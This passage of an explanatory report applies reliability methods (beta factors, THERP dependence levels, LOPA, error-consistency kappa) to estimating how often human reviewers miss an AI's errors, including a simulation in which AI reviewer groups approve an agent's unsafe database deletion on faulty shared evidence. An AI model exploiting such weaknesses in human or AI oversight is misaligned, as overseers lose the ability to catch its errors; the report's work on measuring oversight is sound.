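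That score could be much too low. The beta-factor model reproduces the overlap between people's errors and Sonnet's in Shi and colleagues' experiment only if a shared cause occurs on about 18% of the questions and accounts for 52% of Sonnet's errors. (These figures come from an exact version of the formula, because the one above works only for rare failures.) No set of answers to the IEC checklist gives a β above 10%. Shared difficulty is probably a better explanation than any single cause, but a safety argument needs an estimate of the overlap whatever produced it, and the checklist estimate would have left out most of it.

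#### When the two failure rates differ

Beta also becomes ambiguous when the two failure rates are unequal. Suppose an AI misses 1% of hazards and a person misses 20%, so the hazards they both miss can't exceed 1% of the total. If the person misses every hazard that the AI misses, β is 100% as a fraction of the AI's failures but 5% as a fraction of the person's. An engineer who reads "β = 5%" in a safety argument may think the two fail almost independently, even though the person catches none of the hazards the AI misses.

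When two units fail at different rates, engineers sometimes replace both rates with their geometric mean, here 4.5%. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that this can give unrealistic results when the rates are far apart. It does so here, because with β = 0.3 the shared part would be 1.3% of hazards, more than the AI misses in total.

For human review it is better to define β as the fraction of the AI's errors whose cause also makes the reviewer miss them. The conditional miss probability is then

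P(miss given AI error) = β + (1 − β) × m

where m is the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's other errors. If m is 10% and β is also 10%, the reviewer misses 19% of the AI's errors, and review reduces risk by a factor of 5.3 instead of 10. Bringing m down to zero would raise the factor only to 10. Human reliability analysts use a formula of the same shape for actions that depend on an earlier failure.

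This version fixes the arithmetic, but β still can't be negative. The model therefore can't represent a person and an AI who fail together less often than independence predicts, as some of Almeida and colleagues' human–AI pairs did. Setting β to zero for such a pair gives human review too little credit, but that error is on the safe side.

#### Changing models and reviewers who react

A more serious difficulty is that a reviewer, unlike a pump, responds to the other component's output. A persuasive explanation from the AI can lead her to accept a wrong answer. A 1980 definition of common-cause failure, which Rausand and Lundteigen call perhaps the most comprehensive, excludes such cases because one failure has led to the other. Engineers call this a cascading failure and treat it as a separate kind of dependence. A β estimated from people and AI models working separately would leave it out.

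The rates also have to stay stable long enough to measure. Plant operators can pool years of records from similar pumps, but a developer may replace its model within months and make the old records obsolete.

Engineers need records to find out whether a checklist's questions are the right ones. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, compared the IEC checklist with past railway incidents and found that most common-cause failures came from operations, while the checklist concentrates on design. Govardhan Rao also notes that a 2024 update to another part of the standard left the beta method unchanged, with nothing on AI. If the questions fit railways poorly, there is little reason to trust their scores for a person reviewing a language model's work.

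### Planting a shared fault

Another approach is to create the shared cause on purpose and observe the effect. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes how to do this for groups of AI reviewers that vote on risky changes to computer systems. In one example, an AI agent proposes to delete a database copy that a monitoring service wrongly reports as idle. If three reviewers all consult that service, their votes rest on the same faulty evidence.

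The measure is a difference between two probabilities:

effect of the fault = P(group fails, fault planted) − P(group fails, no fault)

Because the experimenter decides when the fault is present, the difference isolates the fault's effect. A correlation between the reviewers' errors can't isolate it, since the correlation might come from hard cases or some other cause.

He and Yu tried the measure in a simulation. They programmed each reviewer to accept false evidence with a set probability, independently of the others, and let a majority of three decide:

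| Group | Unsafe changes approved, no fault | Unsafe changes approved, fault planted |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, one source | 0.2% | 97.3% |
| Different models, one source | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| Same model, separate sources | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Different models, separate sources | 0.7% | 6.7% |

The simulation illustrates how reviewers who err independently once the fault is present can still fail together almost every time. No real model or person took part, so the percentages reflect the probabilities that He and Yu chose. The table is not evidence that using different models is useless, because the simulated models differed in little more than name and the comparison left out flaws that copies of one model would share. He and Yu have written 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them.

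The same experiment would work for a person and an AI. A team could put an outdated page into the manual for a random half of the cases, let the AI write its reports from that manual, and have reviewers check the reports against the same manual. A second group of reviewers could check the same reports against a correct copy. Comparing the two groups would show how much a separate source of evidence helps.

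To calculate the risk from this result, the team also needs to know how often the fault occurs in ordinary work. If the AI follows the outdated page 90% of the time and reviewers miss 80% of the resulting errors, 72% of the affected cases end in harm. If 1% of real cases depend on an outdated page, this cause alone produces harm in 0.72% of all cases. Yet an AI error rate of 2% and a reviewer miss rate of 10% would seem to imply harm in only 0.2% of cases from all causes together.

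That frequency can be hard to find. Rausand and Lundteigen describe this difficulty for a related model, in which shocks strike a system at random and each unit has some chance of surviving. To estimate how often shocks occur, engineers must also record the ones that did no damage, which are easy to overlook. For a manual, somebody could check a sample of pages against the original documents. The team would still need a beta factor for the shared causes it had not thought to plant.

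## How do human reliability analysts treat a check that depends on an earlier failure?

Human reliability analysis, a branch of risk assessment, estimates how often people will make mistakes and uses the result in a model of the whole plant. Its analysts have long had to account for one person checking another's work, and their standard formula has the same form as the adapted beta factor above. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the formula in a draft of *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, written for the US nuclear regulator and finalized in 1983. The method is called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

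Swain and Guttmann imagine that Person A does a task and Person B, who is equally accurate, checks it. If the two were independent, the probability that A errs and B misses the error would be the square of A's error probability. They call this case "most unusual". They also think it unlikely that B would miss every error A makes, so the analyst has to find a value in between.

### Five levels of dependence

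Let k be the basic error probability, which is the probability that somebody fails at a task when no other task affects it. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, and each level has a formula for the probability of failure given that the preceding action failed:

| Level | Formula | Weight on certain failure | Result if k = 0.01 | Result if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero** | k | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
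| **Low** | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 1/20 | 0.06 | 0.145 |
| **Moderate** | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 1/7 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| **High** | (1 + k) / 2 | 1/2 | 0.505 | 0.55 |
| **Complete** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each formula is a weighted average of k and 1, the probability of certain failure. For a reviewer of AI output, k would be the reference miss rate and the result would be the conditional miss probability.

Even at low dependence, the probability that a check fails after an earlier failure can't fall below about 0.05. Cutting k, the check's failure probability without dependence, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 lowers this probability only from 0.0595 to 0.0501. Review therefore can't reduce risk by more than a factor of 20 at low dependence, 7 at moderate and 2 at high, however good the reviewer is at catching other errors.

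The same level of dependence can produce different coincident-failure ratios, depending on the reviewer's k. Low dependence means a ratio of about 6 when k is 0.01, but only 1.45 when k is 0.1.

Swain and Guttmann chose the weights without measurements, by trying several scales and keeping the one that gave believable answers for nuclear plants. On a logarithmic scale, two tasks with low dependence and error probabilities of 0.003 would both fail about 4 times in 100,000, which they thought was too rare for people. Evenly spaced levels made low dependence too different from none. They called the chosen values interim and told analysts to use real data wherever it existed, but analysts still use the same formulas more than four decades later.

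### How analysts choose a level

Swain and Guttmann offer guidelines for judging dependence. Dependence rises when two actions are close together in time or space or serve the same function, and when the people involved are alike in status, training and responsibility. An analyst who can't decide between two levels of dependence should choose the higher.

They illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. If someone adds a column of figures twice in a row in the same order, dependence between the two attempts is high. If the second attempt goes from the bottom up, dependence is low but not zero, because the person may misread a 3 as an 8 both times. After a day's wait, the two attempts are practically independent. Waiting doesn't help much with an ambiguous instruction on the form, because the person will probably misread it the same way again, so dependence is high or complete.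 It is also complete when a client gives a tax firm false but believable expense records, because the firm has nothing to check them against. A reviewer who sees only an AI's summary, and not the documents behind it, likewise has nothing to check it against.

Dependence can also vary with the size of the error. In another of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician sets up test equipment wrongly and then uses it to adjust three instruments. They judged that he would make all three adjustments without becoming suspicious one time in ten if the adjustments were small, and one time in a thousand if they were large. They estimated these figures directly because they trusted them more than any figures the five levels could give. Using a single level for all of an AI's errors would average over such differences.

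SPAR-H, a simplified method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2005, keeps the five formulas but replaces much of the judgement with a worksheet. The analyst records whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether the crew receives additional cues before the second. Dependence is complete if the same crew acts again soon afterwards in the same place. If a different crew performs the second action, dependence is moderate when it follows soon afterwards and low when it comes later. In a series of checks, dependence is at least moderate for the third error in a row and at least high for the fourth. This rule is consistent with Han's calculation, in which each further check misses a larger share of the errors that reach it.

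Analysts disagree about how often to apply dependence. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H* starts from the premise that analysts should not expect to apply it often, and gives guidance against overusing it. Swain and Guttmann, by contrast, consider complete independence unusual in human actions. This disagreement matters because the levels are far apart. With a k of 0.01, moving from zero to low dependence cuts the credit for a check from a factor of 100 to about 17.

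### Should joint errors have a minimum probability?

If three people in a row each miss 1% of errors, an analyst who treats them as independent will calculate that only one error in a million gets past all three. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to be suspicious of such low numbers and to reconsider the level of dependence. Later practice set a minimum joint human error probability, which is the lowest probability an analyst may assign to any combination of human errors.

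The argument for a firm floor is that analysts may assume independence without justifying it, or divide one task into so many steps that the product of the error probabilities becomes unrealistically small. The software that calculates plant risk discards very improbable accident sequences, so a sequence with an underestimated probability can be dropped before anybody reviews it. But a floor doesn't account for the particular people and tasks. When the floor determines the answer, two checks by separate teams get no more credit than two checks by the same tired person.

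A recent method from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, keeps the floor but narrows its use. As Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) explain in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, analysts first look for a believable way one cause could make several actions fail, such as a misleading procedure that governs all of them. They add that cause to the risk model as a separate event, much as engineers do for a fault shared by several pumps. They then add the floor as another event to cover any causes they missed.

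They think a crew could fail any combination of actions because it misjudges the situation and pursues the wrong goal. If the other shared causes are negligible, they recommend giving this one a probability of 5 in 100,000 when the crew has more than an hour and 5 in 10,000 when it has less. These numbers also rest on judgement. Reviewers who examined the method in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws but asked for more documentation of how analysts identify the shared causes.

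Floors of this size would barely limit claims about human review of AI. If an AI makes a serious error in 2% of its reports, a joint floor of 5 in 100,000 still permits the claim that the reviewer misses only one error in 400. The 5% floor on the reviewer's miss rate under low dependence is far stricter.

### Estimating dependence from a simulator

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, try to replace the judged weights with measured ones. They first reduce the five formulas to one:

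P(second action fails given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a) × k

Here a is the degree of dependence, which runs from 0 for independence to 1 for certain failure. Setting it to 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2 gives back THERP's three middle levels. If the first action fails in w trials, and both actions fail in m of those, the observed probability is m/w. Solving for a gives

a = (m/w − k) / (1 − k)

Yang and Park set any negative value of a to zero. For the reviewer who misses 10% of reference errors and 40% of the AI's errors, a is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 33%, which is between moderate and high dependence.

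Their data come from students who ran a simplified nuclear simulator. Professional operators had used it too, but they rarely made errors on it. The students had to raise a reactor's power from 2% to 50% by following a written procedure, and Yang and Park picked out 11 important actions. They give results for eight pairs as examples:

| Procedure steps | Trials in which the first failed | Trials in which both failed | Estimate of a |
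|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 8.4 | 25% | 2 of 15 | 53% |
| 4.1 and 9.2 | 25% | 1 of 12 | 33% |
| 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 | 6% | 1 of 16 | 100% |
| 5.2 and 6.3.1 | 13% | 1 of 15 | 53% |
| 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 | 13% | 2 of 15 | 100% |
| 6.3.2 and 8.3 | 13% | 1 of 15 | 50% |
| 8.4 and 8.7.1 | 33% | 1 of 15 | 20% |
| 8.4 and 9.2 | 33% | 1 of 12 | 25% |

The estimates run from 20% to 100%, and Yang and Park conclude that no single level can represent them. The counts are too small to show that, because each estimate rests on the one to five trials in which the first action failed. The 100% for steps 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 means that the one student who failed at the first step also failed at the second. The 95% confidence interval for that pair, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.5% to 100%. For steps 8.4 and 8.7.1, where one failure in five was followed by another, it runs from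 0.5% to 72%. In all six pairs with a single joint failure, the interval includes both low and high dependence. All eight pairs also had at least one joint failure, and a pair with none would have scored zero, so the examples are weak evidence of how strong dependence usually is.

#### The borrowed value of k

Yang and Park set k to 0.001, the standard SPAR-H value for carrying out an action, rather than measuring it. They reasoned that earlier actions may already have influenced every action in the experiment, so the students' own failure rates were not free of dependence.

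But 0.001 is far too low for these students, who failed at step 8.4 in a third of all trials. If k for that step is 0.33 instead of 0.001, the estimate of a for steps 4.1 and 8.4 falls from 53% to 30%. The right value of k is probably between the two, since 0.33 includes some influence from earlier steps. With k at 0.001, the method counts nearly all of the students' general proneness to error as dependence. A comparison with the students who got step 4.1 right would have separated general proneness to error from dependence better, but with so few trials the result would still have been very uncertain.

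A wrong k does no harm when it is used with the a calculated from it, because together they return the observed failure rate. The error appears when an analyst uses that a in another setting. Combining an a of 53% with a more realistic k of 0.33 predicts that students who fail at step 4.1 will also fail at step 8.4 in 69% of trials, but the observed figure was 53%. A team that measures how many of an AI's errors its reviewers miss, but takes the reference miss rate from a handbook, will get an equally unreliable degree of dependence. If the handbook's rate is too high, the team will underestimate the dependence.

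#### Which pairs fail together?

Yang and Park also examined whether dependence varied with six features that the two actions in a pair could share: screen area, procedure page, type of mental activity, task type, component type and error type. Dependence was lower when the screen area, task type or error type differed. It was higher when the mental activity differed, perhaps because a diagnosis and the action that follows from it form a single task. Procedure page and component type had no significant effect.

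The reported p-values imply that this analysis used over 40 pairs, not just the eight examples. But those pairs reuse the same 11 actions and the same students, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. The six features explain 37% of the variation in a, and for some combinations of features the fitted equation predicts a degree of dependence of 131%, which is impossible. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are collecting more data. Their estimator is still useful for human review of AI, where a team could collect hundreds of AI errors instead of five.

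### Modelling the cause of the dependence

A level of dependence gives no reason why one failure makes another more likely. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, propose to model the reasons with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached to the links. They distinguish three ways in which one human action can depend on another:

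- In sequential dependence, the second action is needed only after a particular outcome of the first. This alone doesn't change the probability that the second one fails.
- In static causal dependence, both actions share a condition such as a confusing procedure. Failure of the first is evidence that the condition is bad, which raises the estimate for the second.
- In dynamic causal dependence, the first failure changes the conditions for the second, for instance by leaving the crew with less time or more stress.

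The calculation for a shared condition is the same as in the easy-and-hard example, where an AI error raises the probability that the case is hard from 10% to 69%. A network can also include the AI's persuasive explanations as a separate influence on the reviewer, whereas a single level would combine that influence with the shared condition. Keeping them separate lets the team see which number to measure again when the model or the task changes.

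However, somebody has to supply every probability in the network. Cheng and colleagues have so far published only a demonstration of static dependence, for a crew that opens steam valves by hand after a nuclear plant loses power. The second action arises only if the first succeeds, so the example shows how success lowers the probability of a later error but not how failure raises it. The NRC took a similar approach in a general method it issued in 2021, in which analysts assess how failure of one action changes the context of the next.

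### When the earlier failure is the AI's

Suppose an analyst uses the SPAR-H worksheet for a person who reviews an AI's report minutes after the AI wrote it, with no other source of information. If the AI and the reviewer count as the same crew, the dependence is complete and the review earns no credit. If they count as different crews, the dependence is moderate, and a reviewer with a k of 10% reduces risk by a factor of 4.4. The worksheet's designers had no reason to decide whether an AI and its reviewer are the same crew. Swain and Guttmann's advice about similar people is no easier to apply, because an AI has no status and its training has little in common with a person's.

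Shi and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with these levels. People gave the wrong answer to 37.5% of questions overall but to 63% of those that Sonnet got wrong, so *a* is about 41%, a little below high dependence. Among raters who had seen Sonnet's candidate answers, the 63% rises to 79% and *a* to about 66%. Even allowing for the choice of hard questions, an analyst who chose low dependence because people and AIs seem very different would have greatly underestimated the dependence.

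Swain and Guttmann also assume in THERP that dependence between people works largely through their reaction to a failure. Their examples are an alarm that makes an operator more careful and anxiety that makes the next error more likely. Both require somebody to notice the first failure. A reviewer usually doesn't know that the AI has erred, so neither effect can occur. She instead sees a fluent and possibly convincing wrong answer, which THERP's guidelines on time, place and crew do not cover.

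The formulas also assume that dependence is never negative. Swain and Guttmann ignored negative dependence because workers in nuclear plants normally cooperate and cases such as rivalry between them are rare. Like the beta factor, the formulas therefore give too little credit to a person and an AI that find different things hard.

The most serious difficulty may be that the level of dependence changes over time. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, considers nuclear regulators who use AI to help review safety evidence. Stein argues that automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking it, is a problem of human and organisational reliability rather than a fault in the AI. The question for a risk assessment is then "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" Reviewers who find the AI nearly always right learn that checking is usually a waste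 of time. Stein warns that their performance when the tool is introduced may not predict their performance two years later.

In THERP's terms, *a* would rise as the AI improves. Suppose that an AI errs in 2% of reports and that its reviewers would miss 5% of those errors if their failures were independent of the AI's (*k* = 5%). With low dependence, they miss 9.75%, so 0.195% of reports go out with an error. A better model then cuts the AI's error rate to 0.5%, but after a year of good results the reviewers' dependence has become high. They now miss 52.5% of its errors, so 0.26% of reports go out with an error, a third more than before.

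These figures are invented, and Stein gives no probabilities to replace them. Direct evidence from nuclear regulation is scarce because regulators have hardly begun to use such tools, so the argument relies mainly on studies of medicine, aviation and air defence. Stein recommends that organisations occasionally insert known errors without warning and track how many the reviewers detect. If the inserted errors resemble the AI's own, each round gives a new estimate of the conditional miss probability, so analysts do not have to choose a level of dependence.

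## When may an operator's response count as an independent protection layer?

Engineers in the chemical industry treat dependence more bluntly than human reliability analysts do. They give a human check no credit unless it is independent enough of an earlier failure, rather than estimating how strongly it depends on that failure. They use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which several companies developed in the 1990s. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of AIChE, published the main textbook in 2001 and a guide to choosing layers and failure rates in 2015. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) says companies have probably carried out several million of these analyses. Bridges and Dowell helped invent the method and now advise companies on it.

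### The calculation

LOPA starts from an initiating event, a fault or mistake that will lead to an accident if nothing stops it. The analyst estimates how often the event happens and multiplies by the PFD of each independent protection layer (IPL):

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × ...

If the result is above the company's target, the plant needs another layer or a better one. Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a worked example from a draft of IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508. A reactor loses its cooling water, the pressure rises, and a plastic column may burst and start a fire:

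| Event or safeguard | Value | Frequency so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling water | 0.1 a year | 0.1 |
| Controls on ignition sources | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Control system shuts off the steam | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Operator hears an alarm and shuts off the steam | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Restricted access keeps people away | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Relief valve opens | 0.01 | 0.0000001 |

When a failure of the steam control starts the event, the control system isn't independent of the cause, so it gets no credit and the frequency rises tenfold. The draft still credits the alarm, although that alarm responds to low cooling water, which a steam fault wouldn't cause. Bridges and colleagues say that if the layers aren't independent, analysts can't use LOPA and need an event tree or a fault tree, which can account for dependence.

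### What a human response must satisfy

The draft standard requires an IPL to reduce risk at least tenfold, address a specific hazard, be independent and dependable, and allow regular testing. For independence, the 2015 CCPS criteria say that an operator whose mistake started the event can't also be the layer that stops it, according to *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). The fatigue, distraction or faulty instruction that may have caused the mistake will probably still be present when the operator needs to correct it.

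Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, also exclude colleagues in the same workgroup, including supervisors, because people who work together soon come to trust each other. They usually exclude maintenance staff as a check on operators for the same reason. A separate group can earn credit if it shares no staff with the first, has an incentive to find mistakes, and has records showing that it checks independently. Bridges and Clark normally make an exception when enough time or distance separates the two actions, or when an alarm keeps repeating. No workgroup can earn credit twice in one scenario.

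*Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), from the French industrial risk institute INERIS, covers "verification barriers", which are checks that people make before a dangerous activity begins. These are the nearest equivalent to human review of AI output. INERIS counts a check as independent if a different person makes it or if it is a separate step in the work. For a second check, INERIS allows at most one further factor of ten in risk reduction, instead of multiplying the two failure rates, because colleagues who trust each other may come to informal arrangements.

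The remaining criteria concern whether the person can do the job:

- **Signal.** The operator needs a clear prompt, normally an alarm. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, cites industry guidance that a safety alarm should be easy to tell from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay on view while it is active.
- **Time.** The operator has to notice the alarm, choose an action and complete it before the accident becomes unavoidable. Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes for the decision in a simple process and ten in a complex one. They give no credit in LOPA for diagnosing a novel fault.
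- **Action.** There must be a written response, which operators learn and then practise, typically once a year.
- **Authority.** Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, requires a complete layer to "detect – think – do", and notes that many claims cover only detection. Someone who can raise a concern but can't stop the process is not a complete layer.
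- **Records.** The site must keep evidence that the response works, and somebody must audit it.

### The usual value of 0.1

Analysts normally assign a PFD of 0.1 to an operator response that meets these criteria. Basic LOPA does not let them claim a lower value, and Bridges and Clark give no credit to a response that fails more than one time in ten. However, *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give alarms no credit, while others allow a risk reduction factor of 100.

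HSE regards a PFD of 0.01 as the best an operator's response can achieve, and only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and continues to monitor them. The alarm equipment must also be reliable enough to support that claim. Bridges and Clark give the example of a control-room operator who sees a chemical tank overheating. If she has to phone a colleague to start a water spray, they calculate a PFD of 0.047, which they round up to 0.1. If she can start the spray herself and watch it on video, the PFD falls to 0.005, and they accept a claim of 0.01.

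INERIS works in the opposite direction. It starts with a factor of 100 and lowers it for weaknesses in how the operator gets information, diagnoses the problem and acts. A moderate weakness at one of these stages lowers the factor to 10. The response gets no credit if there are moderate weaknesses at two stages or a serious one at any stage.

The data behind the 0.1 figure are thin. Bridges and Clark rely on Swain and Guttmann's estimates for nuclear control rooms, which give operators a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly within 10 minutes and a 99% chance within 40. The estimates assume one alarm at a time, yearly practice and good working conditions. Nuclear control rooms also have several operators who can respond, while many chemical plants do not. Bridges and Clark add that nuclear operators who requalify every year respond correctly at least 90% of the time within 10 minutes,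 but these operators are unusually well trained.

### Do operators really succeed nine times in ten?

Some specialists doubt that plants achieve this. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to ensure a 90% chance of success, and points out that somebody may have disabled or suppressed the alarm. A serious disturbance can also set off an alarm flood, in which there are more alarms than anyone can act on and an estimate that assumes a single alarm is of little use.

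Bridges and colleagues criticise companies for picking values from a list without validating them. Most of the companies they deal with test their equipment but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. The 2015 CCPS guide didn't help, because it left out the text on how to measure the PFD of a human response. Chambers, who reviewed many LOPA studies for HSE, also found optimistic claims about human reliability, sometimes from teams that had never gone to see how operators did the work.

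Bridges and his co-authors prefer drills as the remedy. Three chemical companies in the United States, Canada and Malaysia used drills to test 12 alarm responses. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. Nobody failed in 98 drills, and average response times were 2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. If the responses are similar enough to pool, this is good evidence that operators who know about an alarm respond correctly more than 90% of the time, even if we double the error rate, as Bridges and his co-authors recommend, to allow for the stress of a real event. It is much weaker evidence for any single response, because the companies tested some only five times, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

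The operator also learned from the card that there was an alarm, so the drills didn't test whether anyone would have noticed it. A human reviewer's job is mostly to notice errors, so a drill in which she was shown which paragraph of an AI's report was wrong would reveal almost nothing about her miss rate.

Bridges and colleagues also give a formula for estimating the PFD without drills. For an operator who practises once a year in ideal conditions, it gives about 0.02. But they multiply this by 2 for slight fatigue and by 20 for procedures that are missing or at most 75% accurate, and they describe both conditions as normal for the process industry. Together these raise the PFD to 0.88, which is too high for any credit. Either the plants that ran the drills were much better than normal or the multipliers are too high. Either way, a plant that has never tested its operators has little basis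 for claiming a PFD of 0.1.

### When the system that failed also raises the alarm

Alarms often run through the control system that operates the plant, so they can fail along with it, as the shutdown in Kenexis's pump example could. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes a fuel tank of the kind that overflowed at Buncefield in England in 2005, causing a huge explosion. The gauge that shows operators when to stop filling the tank also triggers the high-level alarm. The alarm can still warn operators if somebody opens the valves to a tank that is already full, but if the gauge sticks, the tank appears to have room and the alarm doesn't sound.

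An analyst can therefore credit the alarm against the valve mistake but not against the stuck gauge. Chambers had earlier described a stricter position at HSE, which would not accept a claim for an operator who relied on the control system's sensor and alarm display. In the reactor example, the alarm was credited because it ran through a different controller from the one that regulated the steam.

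An AI that writes a report and then summarises it for the reviewer is in the same position as the gauge. Its summary corresponds to the level reading, and its warning flag or confidence score corresponds to the alarm. If the AI has misread a patient's record, its summary will probably repeat the mistake, and its confidence score may still be high. The equivalent rule would give the review no credit against an AI's error if the reviewer relies on that AI's summary, flag or score to find it. The review could still receive credit if she worked from the patient's record. The AI's flag could also receive credit as protection against someone else's mistake, such as uploading the wrong file.

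A flag from a second model would be more like an alarm on a separate controller. But different models often fail on the same cases, as Nogueira and colleagues found for programs. A developer would therefore have to show that the second model catches the first one's errors.

A protection layer includes anything that can stop it from working. Bridges and colleagues report that relief valves at several companies failed on 0.1% to 2% of demands, but that staff had left a nearby valve closed, blocking the relief path, 1% to 4% of the time. In human review, a rule that decides which outputs the reviewer sees can similarly keep a faulty output from reaching the reviewer.

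### Ten harmful errors a year

Suppose an AI writes 5,000 reports a year and makes a harmful error in 0.2% of them, or ten a year. The company's target is to let no more than one through. A reviewer credited at 0.1 appears to be just good enough:

10 × 0.1 = 1 harmful error a year

Now suppose that she gets her information from the AI and that her conditional miss probability is 0.55, the value that THERP gives for a basic error probability of 0.1 and high dependence:

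10 × 0.55 = 5.5 harmful errors a year

Review now reduces risk by a factor of 1.8 instead of 10. A strict LOPA would give it no credit and count all ten errors, because the review isn't independent and falls short of a tenfold reduction. An event tree would let the analyst count 5.5 errors if there were evidence for the 0.55. To meet the target, the company would then need another check that missed no more than 18% of the errors that got past the reviewer.

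The same calculation can go wrong even if the reviewer performs as claimed. Chambers recommends that analysts list every initiating event that leads to the same accident, apply to each one only the layers that work against it, and add up the results. Suppose the AI decides which reports need review and sends out four of the ten harmful ones unreviewed. The reviewer misses a tenth of the other six. Then 4.6 of the ten harmful reports get through, so the PFD of the whole layer is 0.46, although the reviewer's own PFD is 0.1.

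### A reviewer of AI-written work against the criteria

The CCPS had plant operators in mind, so applying its criteria to reviewers takes some judgement. For somebody who reads an AI's reports and approves or rejects them, the position is probably as follows:

| Criterion | Typical position of the reviewer | Usually met? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the initiating event | She is not the author, but she reads the AI's reasoning and often relies on its summary | No |
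| Independent of other credited layers | Her team may also have written the AI's instructions or chosen its automated tests | Often not |
| Clear signal | Nothing marks the wrong passage, which reads like the rest | No |
| Enough time | The report can wait for her, but her workload may not allow a thorough check | Varies |
| Defined action | She can reject the report, but has no set procedure for finding the error | Partly |
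| Practice | She rarely faces known errors that somebody has planted to test her | No |
| Authority to act | She can block the report, unless the AI acts before she has finished | Usually |
| Auditable records | The company logs her approvals but doesn't know what she missed | Partly |

The biggest obstacle to applying the 0.1 to reviewers is that it describes people who respond to an alarm, and reviewers get no such signal. A reviewer is more like an operator who walks round the plant looking for leaks. INERIS has separate criteria for this kind of active search, and shares Stein's worry that people who never find a fault will come to think checking is pointless. A check gets no credit if finding the problem takes substantial effort. The AI's errors may also be unlike any the reviewer has seen before, and LOPA gives no credit for diagnosing novel faults.

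A narrower review could come much closer to meeting the criteria. Suppose a pharmacist compares every dose in an AI's treatment plan with the original prescription, blocks the plan if any dose differs, and is regularly tested with planted errors without warning. If she catches at least nine in ten of the planted errors, and they resemble the AI's own dose errors, it would be reasonable to claim a failure probability of 0.1. The claim would cover only doses that differ from the prescription, and she could still approve a plan for the wrong disease.

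## Can the overlap between human and AI errors measure their dependence?

Most teams don't have a record of planted errors like the pharmacist's, but they may have a set of questions that people and an AI have both answered, which is easier to collect. If they know which questions each got wrong, they can count the overlap instead of judging it from a worksheet.

Researchers who compare human and machine vision already measure this overlap. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced a measure called error consistency to test whether people and image classifiers misclassify the same pictures. It applies Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two raters, to whether each one classified a picture correctly.

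### From agreement to a miss rate

Both judges work on the same cases. Observed agreement, c, is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate judges will agree often by chance alone, so Geirhos and colleagues compare c with the agreement that independence would produce. If the person fails on a share p of cases and the AI on a share q, then

expected agreement = (1 − p)(1 − q) + pq

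kappa = (c − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the two fail independently, 1 means they fail on exactly the same cases, and a negative value means they fail together less often than they would by chance.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals make this comparison before they adopt a language model. Their invented example has a doctor and a model diagnose the same 1,000 cases separately:

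| | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 84.5% | 6.0% | 90.5% |
| **Doctor wrong** | 8.0% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| **All cases** | 92.5% | 7.5% | 100% |

Observed agreement is 86.0% and expected agreement is 84.4%, so kappa is only 0.10. This value makes the errors look nearly independent, even though the doctor is wrong on 20% of the cases the AI gets wrong (1.5 of 7.5 percentage points), compared with 9.5% of all cases. If those rates carried over to review, her check would reduce risk by a factor of 5, rather than the 10.5 expected under independence.

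When researchers publish a kappa without the table behind it, the two failure rates are enough to rebuild the table. Let J be the joint failure probability. The two are both right on 1 − p − q + J of the cases, so c = 1 − p − q + 2J, and therefore

J = (c − 1 + p + q) / 2

Dividing J by q gives the share of the AI's failures on which the person also fails.

Suppose the person and the AI each fail on 5% of cases and kappa is 0.3. Expected agreement is 0.905, so observed agreement c is 0.9335 and the joint failure rate J is 0.01675. The person therefore fails on 33.5% of the cases the AI gets wrong, and review reduces risk by a factor of about 3. If their failures were independent, those figures would be 5% and 20.

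With equal failure rates the algebra collapses to

P(person fails given AI fails) = kappa + (1 − kappa) × p

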